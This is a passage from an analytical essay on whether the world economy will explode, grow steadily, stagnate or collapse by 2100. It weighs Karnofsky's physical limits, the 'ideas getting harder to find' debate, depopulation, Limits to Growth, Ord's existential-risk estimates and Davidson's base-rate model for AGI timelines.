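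Organisations and institutions change more slowly than individual users, because many people have to agree. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made efficient, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place.

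Because these obstacles lie outside the AI system, Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a better system would remove them. They say recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops successively better AI, wouldn't remove them either. Nor, they say, should a disappointing new model or a breakthrough change anyone's view of their thesis. But in a footnote they acknowledge that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

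Kapoor and Narayanan have kept to the argument since. In May 2026 they reported in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs. Thompson pointed to average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In the same month, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues described mounting evidence that AI agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Kapoor and Narayanan limit the diffusion argument to economic effects, because someone who wants to use AI to cause harm doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt it.

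Thompson's figures fit the thesis but are only weak evidence against its rivals, because most people who expect explosive growth would also have predicted ordinary growth while the automated part of the economy is small. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects to inferring from gradual effects that AI will follow the pattern of past technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first.

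Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares the thesis with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation in a research lab. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect progress to come from a constant exchange between research and real-world use. If AI can learn what it needs without real-world use, invention and innovation could go much faster than they expect, although hospitals and courts would still have to decide whether to use the results.

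If AI takes 50 years to spread through the economy, it will have done so by the late 2070s, two decades before the century ends. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know what would follow, and compare predicting it to trying to predict electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Their argument therefore supports ordinary growth over the next decade or two much better than it supports ordinary growth in the 2080s, which would also require AI to leave the growth rate unchanged once it had spread, as computers did.

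### The argument that this can't go on

Karnofsky objects that growth of 2% a year cannot be the normal state of the world, because within 8,200 years the economy would have grown by a factor larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. He estimated that number at 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ by dividing the highest figure he could find for the galaxy's mass, 4.5 trillion times that of the sun, by the mass of a hydrogen atom. The estimate is probably too high, since the galaxy also contains heavier atoms. People could not get more atoms from outside the galaxy in time, because nothing can travel more than 8,200 light-years in 8,200 years.

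Energy use would reach its limits sooner. In a 2011 post on his blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy started from US energy use, which has grown by 2.9% a year since 1650. For the world he assumed a lower rate of 2.3%, because this makes energy use grow tenfold every century. Starting from 12 terawatts, it would reach these levels:

- after 275 years, all the power that solar panels of 20% efficiency could supply if they covered every square metre of land
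- after 400 years, all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs
- after 1,350 years, the whole output of the sun
- after about 2,450 years, the output of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy.

The last figure rests on the assumption that the average star is as bright as the sun. If the average star were ten times dimmer, the date would be only a century earlier.

Nuclear fusion would not remove the limit at 400 years, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The rate at which it radiates heat rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If people released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun, the planet would have to radiate twice as much as it does now. Its absolute temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, which would take the average surface temperature from 288 to 342 kelvin,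 or nearly 70°C. A few more decades of growth would raise it to the boiling point of water.

Murphy calls his own assumptions deeply flawed. He expects growth in energy use to slow as the population stabilises, and Do the Math later acknowledged that US energy use had departed from exponential growth in recent decades. He was criticising the assumption, common among governments and other organisations, that the trend would continue.

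Economic growth could outlast growth in energy use. In Resilience's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a dialogue by Murphy, an economist argues that people could use a steady supply of energy more efficiently and for new purposes. If energy use stayed constant from now on, 2% annual growth would require each unit of energy to support 4.3 times as much output by 2100 and about 2,750 times as much after 400 years. This argument is plausible for this century but much less so over several centuries, and Murphy thinks economic growth must eventually end too.

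### Must value be tied to atoms?

Some of Karnofsky's readers raised a similar objection about matter, arguing that an economy's size depends on what people value, so creativity might keep raising the quality of life without using more material. Karnofsky grants that this is conceivable in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Suppose the market valued some new experience at $10⁸⁵, or about 10⁷¹ times what the world now produces in a year. If one person had that experience, the economy would be that large, even though a human body contains only about 10²⁸ atoms.

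Karnofsky then asks how good the experience would have to be. Someone who valued their own life at about one year of world output, and judged gambles only by their average payoff, would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having it. If there were one such person for every atom in the galaxy and all of them took the gamble, they would probably all die.

He also starts from the best second of someone's life and supposes, implausibly, that it is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. A "perfect year" consists entirely of such seconds. If every atom in the galaxy could be a person living a perfect year, an economy growing at 2% would take about 9,000 years to match the total value. Karnofsky's figure is 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, which adds a little more than a century. After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year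 would have to be 20 billion times better than a perfect one.

Karnofsky says he never meant this argument as a mathematical proof. He asks what positive reason there is to expect 2% growth for 10,000 years when the trend is only a couple of centuries old. He finds it more natural to expect that people who understood how to create so much value would rearrange matter to create it and get close to the limit quickly, rather than progress steadily at 2% a year.

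The weakest step in Karnofsky's argument is his assumption that 2% growth means 2% more each year of whatever makes output valuable. Statistical offices instead compare quantities of goods at the prices of nearby years, then chain the annual results together. Over thousands of years, such a chain could show growth by a factor of 10⁷⁰ even if nobody thought life had become 10⁷⁰ times better, because the first and last years would have hardly any goods in common. Karnofsky leaves aside the possibility that growth is partly "fake" in this sense. If it is, GDP could keep growing past his limits, but the growth would mean much less for people's lives.

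### A distant limit and the years to 2100

Karnofsky's argument makes it very likely that growth at today's rate is temporary, at least if growth means more of what people value. But none of these limits is close enough to end it this century. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year from Murphy's starting point in 2011, it would reach about 90 terawatts in 2100. That is little more than 1% of what solar panels on land could supply in his calculation, and the waste heat would warm the Earth by only about 0.05°C. Climate change or scarce materials could disrupt growth much sooner, but those risks don't follow from his calculation.

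A limit thousands of years away is also very weak evidence about when growth will change. If growth must leave its present path at some point in the next 8,200 years, and every year is equally likely, the chance that this happens by 2100 is 74 in 8,200, or less than 1%. From the limits alone, Karnofsky concludes only that this is likely to be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. That could be true even if growth continued at 2% until the year 3000. He bases his expectation of an explosion before 2100 on the long acceleration before the steady period and on what AI may be able to do.

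The short history of steady growth is a better reason to expect a change. Suppose steady growth has lasted 150 years, and the present is equally likely to fall at any point in its total lifespan. The chance that it ends within the next 74 years is then 74/(150 + 74), or about 33%. This rule of thumb deserves some weight when there is nothing better to go on, but in 1920, after 50 years of steady growth, it would have put the chance of an end by 1994 at 60%, and steady growth continued. The rule also counts any lasting change in the growth rate as an end, including a fall to 1% a year as well as explosive growth.

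## The views that growth will stop or civilization will collapse

Steady growth could also give way to stagnation. The best evidence comes from studies of innovation. The United States has kept growth fairly steady only by putting far more effort into research each decade, and it may not be able to keep doing so until 2100.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split economic growth into two parts:

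growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

For the whole economy, they measure growth in total factor productivity. To count researchers, they divide spending on research by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired at that wage. Less talented researchers count for less because they earn less. Research productivity is growth divided by this number of researchers.

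Since the 1930s, research effort in the United States has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Growth in total factor productivity fell by less than half, because the extra researchers made up for most of the decline. On average, research productivity halved every 13 years. At that pace, a country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

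Computer chips are the best-known case. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by 35% a year. Keeping up that pace in 2014 took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Depending on whose research counts, the multiple ranges from 8, on the narrowest measure of the industry's research, to about 350, for Intel alone. But Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so much of its increase reflects the company's own growth.

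Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity for corn, soybeans, wheat and heart disease, and in more than 85% of the listed companies they studied. In 1985, each clinical trial of a cancer treatment was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure had fallen to just over one. But cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s, and so did cotton research on one of their two measures.

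The same data give a rough idea of how fast growth would fade. In their estimate for the whole economy, every 1% rise in productivity reduces the growth that a given number of researchers can produce by about 3.4%. If productivity is growing by 1% a year and research effort stops rising today, growth would halve in about 29 years and fall to a little under 0.3% a year by 2100. That is close to stagnation, but it requires research effort to level off almost at once.

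This estimate also bears on the explosion view, because it corresponds to a value of about 0.3 for the ratio λ/(1−φ), which must exceed 1 for automated research on a fixed number of computers to speed up. For chips alone, the ratio is about 5. AI could therefore cause very fast progress in some technologies but have much less effect on the economy as a whole.

### Are ideas really the problem?

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the usual interpretation that ideas are getting harder to find. It found that patents per unit of research input increased across all US firms over 45 years. Firms that patented more also became more productive, and this link stayed fairly steady. The growth that remained after accounting for patents declined.

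Both sets of findings can be true, because they measure ideas differently. Bloom and colleagues count anything that raises productivity by a fixed percentage as one idea, and they admit that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Fort and colleagues count patents, which vary greatly in value, but their result still weakens the claim that inventors are running out of things to invent. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell instead.

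This disagreement affects how much AI could raise growth. Agglomerations' *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if low output per researcher limits growth, a vast supply of AI researchers is exactly what the economy needs. More researchers, human or AI, would help less if the obstacle is turning inventions into products and getting them to customers.

The number of possible ideas also doesn't look like a limit on growth. *Melancholy Hues* (Naudé, 2023) cites a calculation by the economist Paul Romer. There are more than 94 million ways to pick four of the roughly one hundred chemical elements in order, and there are more recipes using ten elements than seconds since the Big Bang. Most of these recipes are presumably useless, though, and somebody has to find the good ones.

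The Progress Forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them. It argues that growth depends on the balance between the two, and that since growth accelerated over most of history, people have usually improved faster than ideas have become harder to find. This is a fair objection to the view that stagnation is inevitable, but much of the past improvement came from population growth, which may not continue.

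### Inventions that can happen only once

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the Northwestern University economist Robert Gordon argues that growth has slowed because the century after 1870 was unique. Electricity, running water, the car and antibiotics changed nearly every part of daily life, and many of those changes can happen only once. A family that carries water from a well gains a great deal from its first tap but little from a better one. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet, but airline passengers fly no faster today than they did around 1960.

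Gordon thinks computers have transformed a narrower part of life, mainly communication, entertainment and the handling of information. He regards the rapid productivity growth of 1996 to 2004 as temporary and expects growth to return, at best, to the slower rates of 1973 to 1996. He also expects four things to hold back American incomes: an ageing population, rising inequality, government debt and the end of the long rise in schooling.

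Gordon's argument supports slow growth better than it supports stagnation. Income growing by only 1% a year would still double by 2100. For growth to stop by then, each new wave of inventions would have to be weaker than the last, with no exception as large as electricity. AI might be such an exception, and if it could do research itself, it would be unlike any invention in the century he studied.

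### A shrinking population

In its latest projections, the United Nations (2024) expects world population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reports that the UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier. The Overpopulation Project's *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026) reports that the UN has postponed the next revision from July 2026 to 2027.

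The revision may well be lower. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, gives a world fertility rate of 2.2 births per woman in 2025, down from 2.6 in 2007 and barely above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable. China already has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected in 2024. In the UN's low-birth scenario, world population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100, a decline of about 0.5% a year. Wood Mackenzie doesn't expect the UN to lower its projection that far.

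Some of the underlying population figures are poor. Only about a quarter of countries have held a census since the start of the Covid pandemic, according to Engelman (2026), *Demographic and Contraceptive Research Technology and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics*. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, last held a census in 2006–2007.

*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) examines how a permanent decline in population would affect the supply of ideas. Most growth models assume a constant or growing population, so this problem doesn't arise in them. If each generation of researchers is half as large as the one before and every researcher has one idea, a first generation of 100 has 100 ideas, the next has 50, then 25, and the total never exceeds 200. People keep what they already know, so they don't become poor, but living standards level off while the population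 shrinks towards zero.

A real decline would be slower than in this example. If the research workforce shrank by 1% a year, and productivity is now growing by 1% a year, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy implies that productivity would eventually level off only about 55% higher than today. Growth would fall below 0.2% a year by 2100.

Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet" and contrasts it with an "Expanding Cosmos", in which population and living standards both keep rising (Stanford Graduate School of Business). Which path humanity takes could depend on how soon it acts. In his model, a society that waits too long to adopt the best policy can reach a point where even that policy no longer prevents the Empty Planet.

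In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that depopulation is the most likely future because people worldwide will probably choose to have too few children to replace themselves. Their other main claims, according to Morris's review (also titled *After the Spike*), are that a stable population would be better than a shrinking one and that nobody yet knows how to stabilize the population. They also say that depopulation threatens technological and social progress, according to the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Key Takeaways from “After the Spike”* (2025).

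If world fertility settled at 1.6 births per woman, each generation would be about a quarter smaller than the one before. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, the population would be less than one-fourteenth of today's. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that fertility would stay low for so long, because no one can know what people will want, or what raising a child will cost, in the twenty-third century.

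Population decline is a better argument for stagnation after 2100 than before it, because in the UN's central projection the world has more people in 2100 than now. For the argument to apply this century, the population would have to fall at least as early as in the low scenario, or the number of researchers would have to fall while the total population still grows. The second is realistic because fertility in rich countries is already below replacement.

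Poorer countries could offset much of the loss. China and India are far from using all their scientific talent, and barriers have kept many women from becoming inventors. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, a post on the blog For Our Posterity, quotes a paper in which Jones gives both as reasons for optimism, along with AI that assists or replaces human researchers. The world needs such a boost even if its population doesn't decline. The post cites an estimate that temporary factors account for 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in the United States since the 1950s. Without new ones to replace them, annual growth would fall to 0.3%.

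AI would matter most, because Jones's mechanism stops working if machines can do the research. Anyone who expects a falling population to cause stagnation therefore also has to assume that AI will remain a poor substitute for researchers, or that something other than research will limit growth.

### The Limits to Growth

The collapse view has a longer history of specific forecasts that proved wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Instead, famine deaths became much rarer. Naudé credits international trade and synthetic fertilizer, which freed farmers from depending on manure and Peruvian guano. He cites an estimate that nitrogen fertilizer fed 48% of the world's population in 2008.

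In 1972 Donella Meadows and colleagues published *The Limits to Growth*, a report to the Club of Rome, an association of scientists, officials and business leaders. They used a computer model, World3, that links population, industry, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources. In its "standard run", growth continues until the easily reached resources are gone. Industry then spends more and more of its capital extracting what remains, until it can no longer replace worn-out machines. Industrial output falls, farms lose the fertilizer and fuel they depend on, and finally the population falls.

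The book's standard run puts the downturn in the twenty-first century, although Bostrom writes that the book predicted collapse by the 1980s or 1990s. The prosperity of the 1990s therefore doesn't refute the standard run.

In *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021), the sustainability researcher Gaya Herrington compared four World3 scenarios with data on ten variables. She calls the standard run "business as usual", although it ends in collapse, the opposite of what the business-as-usual view predicts. Resilience's *Which future?* (2023) sets out what each scenario assumes and how it ends.

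| Scenario | Assumption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Present policies continue | Collapse as resources run out |
| Standard run with more resources | Twice the resources, same policies | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Very heavy investment in technology | Rising costs cause a steep economic decline, but no full collapse |
| Stabilized world | A shift from industrial growth to health, education and environmental protection | Output and population level off |

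Herrington found that the data most closely matched two scenarios, one with doubled resources and one with comprehensive technology. In both, industrial output stops growing within about a decade of her study. The data matched the stabilized world scenario least closely.

The good fit is only weak evidence for a collapse. Industrial output rises in both scenarios until the downturn, and the data so far cover only the rise. Someone who expected steady growth would have predicted much the same figures, so the Bayes factor is close to 1. The coming decades will be a much better test, because output peaks before 2050 in all three scenarios that end in decline.

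Economists objected to the model itself. In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), William Nordhaus argued that the equations of the model from which World3 developed had little basis in data and left out how people respond to scarcity. When copper becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, so mining companies look for more, manufacturers use less or switch to aluminium, and inventors have a reason to find alternatives. If technology keeps improving and other materials can replace enough of a scarce resource, growth could continue for a very long time despite that resource's finite supply.

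This objection works better against the resource shortage in the standard run than against the pollution in the scenario with doubled resources. Companies pay for copper, but they often pay nothing for the damage they do to the atmosphere, so they have no rising price to respond to as the damage grows. Governments would have to use taxes or rules to make them respond.

Climate change is the obvious example. Bostrom cites the Stern Review, a report for the British government that some critics considered too pessimistic. It estimated that unchecked warming would be equivalent to permanently cutting consumption per person by 5% to 20%. At 2% annual growth, even a 20% loss would set incomes back only about 11 years. Climate change would have to do far more damage than this to end growth by 2100, perhaps through wars or simultaneous crop failures that are not reflected in such averages.

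### Why societies have collapsed

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter draws on past collapses to argue that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, armies, roads and colonies. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones cost more and achieve less. Eventually a society spends so much on maintaining itself that it has little left for the next crisis, and if it cannot simplify in time, it collapses.

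Tainter, like Bloom and colleagues, describes falling returns to solving problems. But the economy has so far kept growing despite falling returns to research. A collapse by 2100 would require the returns to complexity as a whole to turn negative across the world economy, and nobody has a way to measure how close that point is. Cheap energy or labour-saving AI could delay that point by lowering the cost of running complex institutions.

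In *Collapse*, Jared Diamond puts more weight on environmental damage, such as deforestation and soil loss. Bostrom singles out Diamond's idea of "creeping normalcy", in which people accept a slow decline because each year looks much like the last, though they would have resisted the same change if it had been sudden.

Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, blames inequality and domination for the collapse of societies. His *Goliath's Curse* (2025) covers the rise and fall of hundreds of societies over about 5,000 years. He argues that rulers who extract more and more from everyone else leave their states fragile, so that a drought or an invasion can bring them down. He also argues that many ordinary people were better off afterwards, citing evidence that people grew taller after the fall of Rome. He expects a modern collapse to be harsher because most people today cannot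 grow their own food, states have nuclear weapons, and the economy connects almost everyone.

Bostrom points out that every past collapse was local and that other societies carried on. To infer a collapse of world civilization from this history, Kemp and others must assume that global connections spread failure faster than help. Trade can spread either, since it lets a country with a failed harvest buy food abroad but also makes countries dependent on distant suppliers.

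### Putting numbers on the end of civilization

The best-known estimates of the worst outcomes come from *The Precipice* (2020) by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. An existential catastrophe, in his sense, either kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's potential, for example through a collapse from which nobody could ever recover. He gives these probabilities for the next hundred years:

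| Cause | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI with aims that conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human causes nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other foreseeable human causes | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
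| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

The low estimates for natural causes are the best supported. Humanity has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of killing everyone each century, our chance of surviving that long would have been about 2 in a billion. The other estimates are judgements about technologies with little or no track record. Ord warns that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

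AI accounts for more than half of Ord's estimate, so someone who thinks advanced AI won't arrive this century should reject most of it, along with the explosion view. The other causes add up to about 9%.

Earlier authors also gave high figures, though not always for the same event. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity dies out within five centuries at 30%, or about 7% per century if the risk is constant. Bostrom argued in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, but he set no time limit. He also cites the astronomer Martin Rees as giving humanity no better than even odds of surviving this century, but Rees was writing about "our present civilisation", which could end with billions of people still alive.

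Bostrom suspects such figures are biased upwards, because people who think the danger is serious are more likely to write books about it. Forecasting tournaments reduce this problem because they draw on people who had no prior interest in the subject.

### Recovery and repeated collapse

Most conceivable disasters would leave survivors. If a pandemic killed 95% of people, about 410 million would remain, twice the population in the year 1 by Bostrom's figures. Growing at 1% a year, the population would take about 300 years to return to its present size. The economy might recover sooner, since survivors would inherit books, tools and large amounts of refined metal, but probably not by 2100 if the disaster came late in the century.

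The long-term effect of a collapse depends greatly on whether civilization recovers. Bostrom finds it hard to imagine a collapse that people survive but civilization can never recover from. Naudé considers societal collapse inevitable but thinks that, if people manage it well, it could clear away obsolete structures and lead to an economy as different from today's as industry was from hunting and gathering.

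If civilization can recover once, it might collapse again. Bostrom doubts that a cycle of collapse and recovery could go on forever, because its cause would have to bring down every civilization without ever killing everyone. If collapse depended on bad luck or bad government, some civilization would eventually avoid it. The cycle could continue only if a finely adjusted mechanism kept civilization's level of development within a narrow range.

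Even a modest chance of leaving the cycle in each round becomes a large chance over many rounds. Suppose each round has a 10% chance of ending in extinction and a 10% chance of producing a civilization that lasts. The chance that the cycle is still going after 20 rounds is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Recurrent collapse could last many thousands of years, but humanity would most likely eventually die out, settle into a stable civilization, or change into something posthuman.

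## The view that radical change will come, but only after centuries

The conservative view is that the technologies behind the explosion view will come, but long after 2100. According to Karnofsky, people who hold this view believe that today's AI has basic limits that enthusiasts underestimate, that building machines that reason as well as people will take an enormous number of scientific breakthroughs, and that settling the galaxy will take longer still, even with such machines. He suggests 500 years for the milder version of the view, about the time since the Scientific Revolution began.

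The premise about space is the easiest to accept, since a trip to the nearest star would take about 75,000 years at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe. But transformative change doesn't require leaving the solar system, so the conservative view of this century depends on its premises about AI.

Those premises are compatible with impressive progress. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus liked his brother Stuart's comparison to a monkey that climbs a tree and thinks it is making progress towards the moon. The monkey gets higher with each branch, but no tree reaches the moon. If current AI methods are like the tree, better results each year are no evidence that human-level reasoning is close.

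### What language models may lack

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs. He considers large language models, which learn by predicting text, a dead end on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as a person. *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, in the Hindustan Times, reports his reasoning from a talk in February 2026. The public text on the internet totals about 10¹⁴ bytes. A child takes in that much through the eyes in four years, at a little under 2 megabytes a second for 11 waking hours a day. LeCun concludes that text alone is far too little to learn from, and points out that no robot can yet do what a cat can do.

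He thinks AI needs a "world model", an internal simulation that predicts the consequences of an action, because a system without one cannot plan. Predicting the next word works because language is made of separate symbols. In his view, the same technique fails for video and other sensor data, which are continuous and noisy.

The comparison with children is weaker than it seems, because children born blind take in almost none of that visual data yet grow up to reason as well as anyone else. Developers also train their systems on images, video and trial and error, so a limit on learning from text wouldn't apply to everything they are building. LeCun's claim about prediction is more serious, and it will be tested by what his company and its rivals manage to build.

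The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to how people measure AI progress. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which he wrote with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, argues that high benchmark scores come from increasingly sophisticated statistical approximation. AGI originally meant flexible competence that carries over to unfamiliar situations, and they see no evidence that any system has it. Marcus adds in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that the "scaling laws", by which more data and computing power produce better models, are only observed regularities, like Moore's law, and could fail.

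Scaling could stop working, but its record so far is still evidence that it will continue. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, published in July 2026, found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. It attributed the doubts mostly to a hunch that such a crude strategy couldn't produce superintelligence.

Ege Erdil, the more cautious of the two forecasters in the 2025 podcast, has a different reason to expect slow progress. People vary enormously in some abilities, such as chess. Computers needed about 100,000 times as much computing power, counting better software as well as faster hardware, to go from the level of an ordinary club player to that of a world champion. People differ much less in handling objects, which suggests that evolution has already optimised that ability and that it will be hard for machines to match.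 Erdil thought the same was true of common sense and carrying out plans. AI had made much less progress on these than on mathematics, and his example was a model that took about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game. That example is out of date, since AI agents now do some long tasks with little help, but the argument still applies to physical work.

### Decades of delay

Many researchers doubt current methods. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a March 2025 survey by the AAAI, a professional association, in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The survey is more than a year old, and its question was about whether this method would work, not when AGI would arrive.

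Most of the prominent doubters expect a delay of years or decades, not centuries. In June 2026 LeCun said that human-level AI would not arrive "next year", but according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he hopes that his own approach may lead to it. In 2024 François Chollet, another critic of language models, accused OpenAI of setting back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He probably does not expect AGI to take centuries, since a delay of that size would then hardly matter.

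Erdil was once closer to the conservative view. Before he knew much about AI, he might have guessed that growth of 30% a year was 200 years away. By 2025 he thought AI that could do any remote job was about 30 years away, down from 40 in late 2023, partly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he predicted. Barnett asked why someone whose estimates keep getting shorter doesn't shorten them further now. Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to reveal a bias.

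Marcus gives no date, but in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* he welcomed a remark by Altman, the head of OpenAI, that there is probably another new architecture to find. Altman expected it to be as big an advance as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was over its predecessor, the LSTM. The LSTM dates from 1997 and the transformer from 2017. If breakthroughs of that size keep coming every twenty years, there is time for four more before 2100. A conservative has to believe that AGI needs more than four such breakthroughs, or that they will come more slowly.

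### A base rate for something nobody has built

Nobody can count the missing breakthroughs in advance, so Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tries to estimate when AGI will arrive without any opinion about current methods. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI began as a field at a Dartmouth College workshop, and has since heard only how much effort researchers have made and that they haven't succeeded. He counts a program as AGI only if it costs no more than a human doing the same work.

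The traditional tool for this problem is Laplace's rule of succession:

chance of success on the next try = (successes so far + 1) / (tries so far + 2)

If each year is one try, there have been 70 failures from 1957 to 2026, so the chance for 2027 is 1/72. But the same rule would have given the founders a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. If each month were one try, their chance within ten years would have been 99%. Nobody should have been that confident about such an ambitious project.

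Davidson replaces the initial 50% with a first-year chance of 1/N, which represents how hard the problem looked before anyone started. In the simplest version of his method, the chance for the next year after n years of failure is:

1 / (N + n)

His central choice for N is 300. After 70 failures, the annual chance has fallen from 1/300 to 1/370. The chance that 2027 passes without AGI is 369/370, the chance that 2028 does too is 370/371, and so on up to 442/443 for 2100. Multiplying these 74 fractions gives 369/443, or about 83%, because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance of AGI by 2100 is therefore about 17%.

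Seventy years of failure lowered the annual chance by less than a fifth, so most of the pessimism comes from the choice of N. The failure so far only weakly supports the conservative view, because someone who expected the project to take centuries would not expect it to be finished yet.

Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with other goals:

| Comparison | First-year chance it suggests |
|---|---|
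| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field set out to build | Above 1/3,000, with 1/300 as a cautious estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

He considers the first comparison the most relevant. It rests on 11 scientific and technological efforts that took a median of 75 years. All of them succeeded, so he lowers the estimate to allow for failures missing from the list. Of the four comparisons, the one with conjectures has the best data, though proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and prefers a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

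The starting date matters too, because it determines how many failures count. Davidson mostly uses 1956. Someone could instead start in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain first became affordable, or around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols. His formula gives these chances of AGI by 2100 if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2026:

| First-year chance | Start in 1650 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
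|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 16% | 51% | 73% |
| 1/100 | 13% | 30% | 37% |
| 1/300 | 10% | 17% | 19% |
| 1/1,000 | 5% | 6% | 7% |

The estimate also depends on how quickly failures should lower it. If they count for twice as much, the 17% falls to about 13%. Davidson combined several versions, some of which count research effort or computing power instead of years, and gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. In 2021 his central estimate for the chance of AGI by 2100 was 20%, with a low estimate of 5% and a high estimate of 35%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives a chance of about 11% by 2050 on his central assumptions.

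The moderate conservative view fits these numbers surprisingly well. With a first-year chance of 1/300 and a start in 1956, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2395, but it also has a one-in-six chance of arriving by 2100. Under this formula, someone who puts the 50% date 500 years from now should still allow a 13% chance by the end of the century. The chance becomes negligible only if the 50% date is far more distant. If that date is 100,000 years away, the chance by 2100 is less than 0.1%.

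### If several breakthroughs are missing

Davidson also considers the possibility that AGI needs many separate breakthroughs. If it does, early success was almost impossible, because researchers would have had to make all of them at once. He keeps the chance of success within the first hundred years fixed at about 25%, so lowering the chance in the first few decades raises it in later ones. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% in the original model, with a first-year chance of 1/300, to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and 6.9% with a hundred.

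This surprising result applies only to someone who has no idea how many of the breakthroughs have already happened. Suppose four are still missing and each has a 38% chance by 2100, independently of the others. The chance of getting all four is about 2%. If each has a 90% chance, the chance of getting all four is 66%. A conservative therefore has to show both that several breakthroughs are missing and that they are hard. LeCun's company is trying to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, and is working on all of these abilities together.

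The largest gap in Davidson's method is that it deliberately leaves out any evidence of how close current systems are to AGI, which is the evidence LeCun and Marcus argue about. The method also needs a definite first try. In a comment on the forum version of Epoch AI's explanation, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a reader called the method useless because no such try exists and nobody can give it a sensible probability. That objection is too strong, because N can also represent a judgement about how likely success was within the first century, and people can compare that judgement with what other research fields have achieved. But the objection is a good reason to use the results only as a rough prior.

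### Less than a pixel

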